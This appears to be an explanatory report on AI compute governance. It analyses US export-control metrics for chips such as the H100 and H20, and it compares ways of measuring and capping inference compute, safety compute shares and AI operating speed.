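A threshold on training operations applies equally to fast and slow chips. Export controls on chips are instead meant to limit how much AI computing another country can do in a given time. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, lists the restricted processors in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. Companies need a licence to send them to China and some other countries. The entry ranks processors by their peak rate of multiply-accumulates, regardless of memory speed, so it can rank a chip far too low for work that memory traffic limits.

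### Total processing performance and performance density

The version of 3A090 published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines a processor's total processing performance, or TPP, as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. The formula multiplies by 2 because each MAC counts as two operations. Datasheets usually count MACs the same way, so an exporter can multiply a datasheet's peak FLOP/s, in trillions, by the number of bits. A chip that reaches 300 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that reaches 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. If a chip supports several bit lengths with different scores, the highest score counts.

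Nvidia's H100 has a score of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the peak rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays the same. In the European Commission's count of training operations, by contrast, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

For chips that handle both sparse and dense matrices, 3A090 uses the dense rate. Nvidia advertises double that rate for matrices with the two-in-four pattern of zeros, and using the doubled rate would give the H100 a score of 31,664. Qualcomm (2025), a chip maker, calls the dense rate a reliable and straightforward measure of peak capability. Qin's timings also support using the dense rate, since the H100's sparse kernels typically fell well short of twice the dense speed.

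Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, which includes the logic dies in all recent AI chips. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 19.4. A processor falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
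|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density test exists because a buyer could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by combining many small chips. If a maker cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would still be 19.4 and all four would need licences. Ten equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both paragraphs, although the buyer would have to connect all ten to do the work of one H100.

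Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score less than 4,800. Two chips with the same score can therefore have different legal status because only one is designed or marketed for data centres.

### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the bureau adopted these criteria in October 2023. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to compare the H20 with the H100 and the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

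| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, dense 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 989.5 | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Memory size (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | 295 | 37 | 206 |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 line, and its density is a little under 3.2. Nvidia made the chip from the H100's die with many of the arithmetic units disabled. Density is TPP divided by the whole die area, including the disabled units, so disabling them lowers both TPP and density.

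The H20 thus has 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput and 119% of its memory bandwidth. The roofline bound is the longer of the arithmetic time and the data-transfer time. It gives these minimum times for a dense 8-billion-parameter model with Llama-3-8B's dimensions.

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, one step, 1 user, negligible context | 4.8 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Decode, one step, 32 users, 8,192 tokens of context each | 15 ms | 13 ms |
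| Decode, one step, 295 users, negligible context | 4.8 ms | 32 ms |
| Prefill, one prompt of 4,096 tokens | 71 ms | 473 ms |
| Training on a million tokens | 49 s | 324 s |

To produce a token for one user, a chip must read 16 GB of weights, which the H20 does faster. The arithmetic takes the H20 only 0.1 ms, so having fewer arithmetic units doesn't slow it down. Prefill and training are compute-bound on both chips, so the H20 takes 6.7 times as long for them, which matches the ratio of the two TPP scores.

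With many users, which chip is faster depends on the length of their contexts. When contexts are negligibly short, the H20's arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights above 37 users, and the H100 is faster above about 44. If each user has 8,192 tokens of context, both chips also spend a lot of time reading caches, which the H20 does faster. The break-even point then rises to about 85 users, assuming the weight multiplications and cache reads run as separate kernels. Neither chip can hold that many users, because the caches would fill the H20's memory at about 74 and the H100's at about 59. For this model at that context length, the H20 is therefore faster, according to the bound, at every batch size that fits.

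A different attention design can reverse this. In Llama-3-8B, four attention heads share each set of keys and values, so the chip performs 4 FLOP per byte of cache it reads. In DeepSeek-V3, 128 heads share one compressed record per token, which comes to about 240 FLOP per byte based on DeepSeek's published dimensions. That is far above the H20's ridge point but below the H100's. For this part of decoding, the H20 would need at least 1.9 nanoseconds per cached token in each layer, compared with 0.34 for the H100. A Chinese company that serves DeepSeek's models with long contexts would therefore gain much less from the H20's fast memory than one that serves Llama.

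#### Measured speeds

Two of the tests described earlier ran the same 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B, one on each chip. Chen, Meng and colleagues measured 153.5 tokens per second for one user on an H20, and Qin measured 136 on an H100. The H20 was 13% faster, while the bandwidths predict 19%. This is only rough support for the prediction, because the two tests used different software and prompts, and Chen's study of memory-bound decoding measured only about 62 tokens per second for this model on an H100. The H20 result does at least show that a chip with 15% of the H100's score need not decode at about 15% of its speed.

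The H100's measured prefill speed is enough to show that the H20 is slower, without a test of the H20. Qin's H100 processed 41,400 prompt tokens per second. Each token takes 14 to 15 billion FLOP, so an H20 running at its theoretical peak could process only about 10,000 per second, and real software would achieve less.

Either the H100 or the H20 could be faster in practice when decoding for 64 users. Qin's H100 produced 6,424 tokens per second, less than half of its roofline bound for short contexts. The H20's bound is about 9,900 tokens per second, which is above the H100's measured speed but below the H100's bound.

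At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 470 million chip-hours on H20s, compared with 70 million on H100s. The H20 might reach a higher utilisation, since slower arithmetic units spend less of their time waiting for data. But even at 60%, the run would take more than 310 million chip-hours.

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap, because generating rollouts is decoding. A lab could generate rollouts on H20s and compute the weight updates on other chips. The H20 is therefore more useful for training than its score indicates. How much more useful depends on the share of time the lab spends on rollouts.

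The commentary *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for arithmetic, which the H200 does 6.7 times as fast, but its memory is only 1.2 times as fast.

### How the rules changed

| Date | Change | Test of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on chips with a score of 4,800 and fast links to other chips | None |
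| October 2023 | TPP and performance density replace the earlier criteria | None |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately | For memory alone |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 | For chips that match the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some exports to China | Under 6,500 GB per second |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access through data centres | None |

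The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) restricted ordinary processors that met two conditions. The chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 GB per second. The rule expressly excluded connections to memory from the second condition. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose links carried 400 GB per second and whose speed at AI arithmetic was unchanged. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

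A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the criteria, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. (In one reply to public comments, the bureau said it had kept the link-speed test, but the adopted criteria do not include it.) The bureau explained that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Exporters had also complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition, and the bureau responded with the MAC formula.

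The stated purpose of the 2023 rule is to control chips for AI training. The criteria served that purpose reasonably well with the H20, which is a poor chip for large training runs. But companies also need chips to run their models, and the criteria had no test for the work that takes most of the time when a model generates text.

The Bureau of Industry and Security first added memory to 3A090 as a separate product, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor in an H100 or H20. It controls stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. That is 240 GB per second for a stack of about 120 mm², and a current one delivers over 800. The entry excludes memory in the same package as a processor if the package's main function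 is processing. A Chinese company could no longer buy the memory stacks by themselves without a licence, but it could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of the same kind of memory inside.

In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The H20's TPP had not changed, so the requirement rested entirely on how fast the chip moves data. The government imposed it by notifying Nvidia and did not amend the published criteria, so another chip maker could not have found the rule by reading 3A090. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

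#### The 2026 criteria

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau had previously reviewed applications to export to China with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second, and the exporter meets other conditions. For example, the total TPP a company exports to China or Macau in a given product cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.

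DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and the bandwidth figure covers all of it, whether inside or outside the processor's package. Bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices can be counted as link bandwidth instead, but it must be included in one of the two totals. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a total processing performance of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, so the bureau appears to have set the limits just above this chip.

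This was the first published rule to limit a processor's memory bandwidth, but it didn't change which chips need a licence. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and die size but twice its memory bandwidth would exceed the 6,500 limit, yet it wouldn't need a licence under the thresholds in 3A090. It would need one only if a separate notice, like the one Nvidia received, covered it.

The most recent change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Under a policy dating from 2009, renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use restricted chips in another country without a licence. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a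 data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a large amount of computing power. It also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies operating there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, summed over a data centre or a group of linked ones, which is equivalent to 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low compared with the largest training runs.

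The bureau says the November rule is about running advanced models as well as training them, but the rule still measures computing power in TPP alone. At 12 million TPP, H200s have 43% more total memory bandwidth than H100s. The control also covers only processors under 3A090 and products containing them, and the H20's specifications put it outside that entry. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes no change to the TPP and density thresholds. So as of December 2026, memory bandwidth can affect how the bureau reviews an application, but the published thresholds for processors still depend on arithmetic and die area.

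### Peak figures, bandwidth and benchmarks as legal tests

Governments used peak figures to control computers long before they controlled AI chips. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records the US adoption of "adjusted peak performance", and a version of that measure still applies to computers. A peak figure is practical for a regulator because it is available before anyone has bought the chip and doesn't change with the model or the software. For TPP, the bureau assumes the highest rate that the maker claims in its own literature, so a maker could understate the figure only by advertising a slower chip to all its customers.

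The obvious weakness of these rules is that a chip's actual speed can be far below its peak. Kinara's *Measuring AI Accelerator Performance in Real Life* (2021) cites an early Google TPU with a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. The chip reached 3% of that peak on one workload, over 90% on another, and 10% or less on half of them. Qualcomm likewise argues that benchmarks and everyday use ultimately show what a processor can do. Both companies sell chips and have an interest in how buyers compare them, but the range Kinara describes is consistent with the gap between decoding and prefill on an H100.

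A benchmark would be closer to real use, but export law would reverse the usual incentive to score high. An exporter that needs to stay below a legal limit could submit slow software for the test and release a faster version after the sale. The effect could be large, since the choice of program changed the speed of Chen's compressed model on the L4 more than threefold. A regulator would also have to choose which task to test. The H20 would probably score about as high as the H100 on one-user decoding, but on prefill it would score less than a quarter as high.

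Measurement is of limited use for checking the maker's specifications. The January rule requires an independent US laboratory to confirm them for every shipment, which it can do by testing a sample. A laboratory that runs ordinary programs can show that a chip is faster than its maker stated, but it can't easily show that the chip is slower. In one test by Jangda and colleagues, PyTorch's kernels reached 65% of the H100's peak, which would correspond to a TPP of about 10,300 for a chip that scores 15,832. To confirm the true figure, the laboratory would have to establish how many arithmetic units are active and how fast they run.

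Memory bandwidth has most of the legal advantages of peak arithmetic. Chipmakers publish it, and it doesn't depend on which model is run. Like peak arithmetic, it is only an upper limit on performance, as Chen's timings on the H100 showed. But a regulator with both figures can calculate both terms of the roofline bound, while TPP gives only the arithmetic term.

The two figures work better as separate limits than as a single score. If the bureau multiplied TPP by bandwidth, the H20 would score only 18% as high as the H100, because its slow arithmetic would outweigh its fast memory. That score would understate the H20's usefulness, since a service can use H20s for decoding and run prefill on chips with faster arithmetic, perhaps made in China. The January rule sets separate limits, and a chip has to be under both to qualify for case-by-case review.

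If 3A090 had included a memory bandwidth threshold of 4,000 GB per second, it would have covered the H20 from the start, and gaming cards would have remained well below the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, more than twice the H20's, but a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth.

The main argument against adding criteria is that chip makers design chips to stay within each limit, as Nvidia did with link speed in the H800 and with TPP in the H20. A test based on DRAM bandwidth would also miss chips that store weights in memory on the processor die. The US company Groq makes one whose memory delivers 80,000 GB per second by Groq's specifications, 20 times as much as the H20's. Because none of this counts as DRAM bandwidth and its TPP is about 6,000, the chip is below both of the January limits. Each chip holds only 230 MB, so an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers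 would need about 70 of them. A rule that covered such chips would therefore have to consider memory size as well as speed.

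## Budgets and limits for running models

Export controls limit which chips a company can buy, while some proposals would limit how it uses the chips it has. Some of these would cap the compute used for inference, which means running a trained model. Others would reserve a share of a developer's compute for customers or safety research, or stop AI systems from working above a set speed. Neither the EU AI Act nor the three state laws contains such a limit, though California's November recommendations include a possible cap on using AI to design its own successors.

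### How inference affects training thresholds

A trained model often gives better answers when it uses more compute per question, for example by reasoning for longer. Developers can use this extra compute in deployment, to answer users, or during training, to generate training material for a successor model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effect on training-compute thresholds depends on which of these uses grows.

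Training thresholds don't count inference in deployment. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. This assumes each tenfold increase in inference is worth a 5.6-fold increase in training. If each were worth only a threefold increase, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states' threshold of 10²⁶.

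This much inference is too expensive to use on every question but affordable for a few. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens. By the 2N rule, the ordinary answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The larger answer needs about 11 chip-hours on H100s at 5% utilisation, which costs about $20 at the rental price of $1.80 per hour. Half a million such answers would take as many operations as training the model did. Ord expects the danger to come first from people who use very large amounts of inference on a few important tasks.

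Ord doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still exceed the thresholds. An earlier version of the analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that rapid growth of inference in deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but the later report says "complicate". Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This fits Ord's concern, but better data or training methods could also explain it.

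One remedy is to test models with a generous inference budget, and the EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute. Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models given extra training to reason at length, but this would make the rule less clear. Regulators could also select models by tested capability. The EU AI Act allows this, according to Ord, but SB 53 does not.

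Inference used during training counts towards the EU threshold. A developer can let a model work slowly on a problem, train a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat the process. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, playing 25,000 games against itself in each cycle. The final version had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move. Without search its rating was 3,055, roughly the level of a professional player. Ord thought it unclear whether the method would work as well for language models.

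The threshold covers a model built this way, but Ord points out that the EU's oversight applies only once the developer places the model on the European market. A company could improve an internal model for months without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore sees great value in making companies disclose what their current systems can do. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because the operations used to build the model already count toward it.

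### Operations, chip-hours, energy and output

A rule on running models could measure at least four quantities.

| Quantity | What a limit would control | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Total arithmetic, and so the number of tokens from a given model | An auditor with token logs and the model's size |
| Chip-hours | How much hardware one use takes away from others | A cloud provider, or an auditor with job logs |
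| Energy | Electricity use and the overall scale of a data centre | The electricity supplier |
| Tokens or tasks per second | How fast AI systems work | An auditor with time-stamped logs, or monitoring equipment on the network |

Operations are easier to count for inference than for training, because a service normally records its tokens to bill for them. An auditor can apply the 2N rule to these tokens, but has to know which model produced each one.

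Chip-hours measure what a developer gives up, because while an H100 is serving customers, the developer can't use it for research, even if its arithmetic units are mostly idle. An auditor can also easily calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period. If the developer's reported uses don't add up to that total, the auditor knows something is missing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

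An electricity supplier can measure a data centre's energy use without access to its computers, which makes undeclared sites harder to hide. But energy readings don't show whether the computers are training models or running them, and a fixed energy limit allows more computing as chips become more efficient.

Output is the closest of the four to what most people care about, which is how much work AI systems do, but it is also the hardest to define. A token from a small model and a token from a large one can differ greatly in value, and a "task" can mean anything from a one-line reply to a week of programming. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. The number of agents possible under a limit on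 chip-hours could therefore vary by a factor of ten or more.

### A 20% cap with opposite verdicts

Suppose a developer spends a million H100-hours on training at 40% utilisation and another million on generating tokens at 5%. The table's energy row assumes that a chip draws 700 watts in training and 70% as much when generating tokens.

| | Training | Token generation | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
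| Chip-hours | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| Energy | 700 MWh | 490 MWh | 41% |
| Operations | 1.42 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 11% |

The operations row is calculated from the utilisation figures. Since the chip-hours are equal, generation's share of operations is 5 ÷ (40 + 5), or 11%. If a law capped generation at 20% of the developer's compute, the developer would be far over the cap if compute were measured in chip-hours, but well under it if compute were measured in operations.

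The developer could comply with a cap on chip-hours by cutting generation from half of its chip-hours to a fifth. Generation would then account for only 3% of its operations. Under a cap on operations, the developer could instead expand generation to two-thirds of its chip-hours.

Generation's share of operations also changes when the software does. If better kernels raised the utilisation of generation from 5% to 10%, the same chips would produce twice as many tokens, and generation's share of operations would rise from 11% to 20%. The share would also reach 20% if the utilisation of training fell from 40% to 20%, even though the developer would generate no more tokens. Generation's share of chip-hours would stay at 50% in both cases.

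The gap would be smaller for actual services than in this example if the law counted prefill as well as decode, because reading long prompts uses the arithmetic units much more fully. It would also depend on batch sizes and context lengths, so a legislator couldn't convert one cap into the other with a fixed factor.

### Proposals to divide a developer's compute

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, responded with four options for domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all of their compute to serve outside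 users. A longer-lasting option would require companies to devote at least 70% of compute to outside users and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check the shares, and companies would have to publish nearly all code and outputs from the safety share, so they would gain little from secretly using it to advance capabilities.

The other two options don't use compute shares. The first would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. The second would cap risk at a set level, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors enforce the cap.

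The outline of the four options doesn't specify whether the 70% and 25% are shares of operations, chip-hours or spending. If the developer in the example had to use 70% of its chip-hours to serve customers, it could use the other 30% for training. But if it had to use 70% of its operations to serve customers, that would take 95% of its chip-hours and leave only 5% for training.

The project's more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), proposes that companies log every job in GPU-hours, convert these into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents", and sort the jobs by purpose. The companies would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. The plan includes an example of a company before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

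| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The change would look much smaller if measured in operations. If both kinds of research ran at 40% utilisation and everything else in use ran at 5%, capability research would still account for half of all operations after the change. Chip-hours are a sensible measure here because the plan would move hardware from one use to another.

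Converting between chips could bring back the same ambiguity. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic as an H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth. Suppose a company trains on 100 H100s and serves customers on 100 H200s. Customers receive 50% of its compute if the company converts by arithmetic and 59% if it converts by bandwidth. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

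Companies might also report capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable if companies did this, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% for capability research could be using 21%. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

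Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for deciding which jobs count as capability research. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they ignore activities that need little compute. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but companies then couldn't use their remaining compute for safety research or to serve customers.

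Disclosures of this kind could also help to enforce rules that don't mention compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model. The company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors, so an auditor needs an account of every chip. Chip-hours account for every chip, even idle ones, whereas an auditor can't tell from a count of operations that a chip is missing from the logs.

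#### A quarter of compute for safety

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a commitment that starts at a set level of capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

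The 25% comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. To set the trigger, ptd compares the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the $3–6 billion cost of an AI-assisted hack in 2026, when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every five points, damage on Chernobyl's scale corresponds to a score of about 203 to 208. The doubling rate is a guess, and ptd calls it heavily simplified.

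The demand for "25% compute" doesn't specify a unit. Since the analogy is with capital costs, the best unit would be chip-hours weighted by the price of each chip. Operations would be a poor unit, because safety work often involves running models to test or monitor them, which can take many chip-hours but few operations.

The proposal also has to specify what the 25% is a share of. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July. That percentage leaves out the compute that serves customers. In Dean and Larsen's first allocation, research with little effect on capability takes 6% of research compute but only 4% of all compute. Raising that research's share to 25% of research compute would require about four times as many chip-hours,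 and raising it to 25% of all compute would require about six times as many.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to ask whether those chips should come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from capability research delays more advanced models, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits to customers. If those benefits are large enough, taking chips from customers does less harm. In one scenario, doing so early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and in a less dangerous scenario, from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

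Gan's model treats compute as a single stock, which suits chip-hours better than operations. With the utilisation figures from the 20% example, a chip-hour moved from token generation to training performs eight times as many operations, so every reallocation changes the total number of operations.

### Limits on how fast AI systems work

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limiting the total computation behind any AI output, including the model's training, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which any system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Security features in the chips could enforce these limits. For example, a chip might need a new licence after a set amount of time, operations or tokens, or it might connect only to approved chips.

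The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define a model's speed as the compute that goes into its next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model running steadily, they approximate this by the total speed of the computing cluster. If that means peak speed, the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. If it means the operations the chips actually perform, the limit allows about 2 million H100s at 5% utilisation.

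Neither reading restricts how fast one copy of a model works. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each copy produces 200 tokens per second, each copy performs 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and about 2.5 million copies could work together under the limit. A single copy running ten times faster would still use only a tiny fraction of the limit.

A cap on total operations also does not limit how fast a model runs. Under a cap of 10²² FLOP per month, this model could generate about 50 billion tokens. A cluster that produces a million tokens per second would reach the cap in 14 hours, and one that produces two million would reach it in 7. Both would generate the same number of tokens with the same number of operations, but an attack or a research project could finish in half the time on the faster cluster.

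Developers can get this extra speed from better kernels or from chips with faster memory. The B200's memory delivers 8 TB per second, more than twice the H100's rate, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* by the investment firm Wing VC. The H200's higher bandwidth alone would make it 1.43 times as fast, so its larger memory probably also helps by making room for bigger batches.

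A cap on the peak arithmetic of a developer's chips would not cap total output either. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the chips' 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, so output per unit of peak arithmetic rose by about 77%. If a regulator had frozen a developer's total peak arithmetic at the start of that year, and the developer had then switched to newer chips at the industry's pace, its output could still have risen by roughly that much.

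Writing the limit in tokens per second would close this gap, but the permitted speed would depend on a measurement that quickly goes out of date. SemiAnalysis reports that new versions of serving software released days apart can each raise performance, so it reruns its benchmarks every night on hundreds of chips. A developer could pass a test and then exceed the limit after a software update. The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each user or to the whole service. A developer could get around a per-user limit by dividing a job among many copies of the model.

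Checking a model's speed would require more detailed monitoring of the data centre than checking chip-hours does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that devices record network traffic and that inspectors rerun random samples of the recorded work in isolation. The records could identify each forward pass, so with reliable time stamps they could also show how fast a model was running.

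The same kind of monitoring could support a simpler rule that a set of chips may only run permitted models and may not train any. Lui (2026) describes checks for this in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* and considers the rule arguably easier to verify than a cap on training FLOP. It needs no limit on operations or tokens. Under this rule, the permitted models could still run as fast as the hardware and software allowed.
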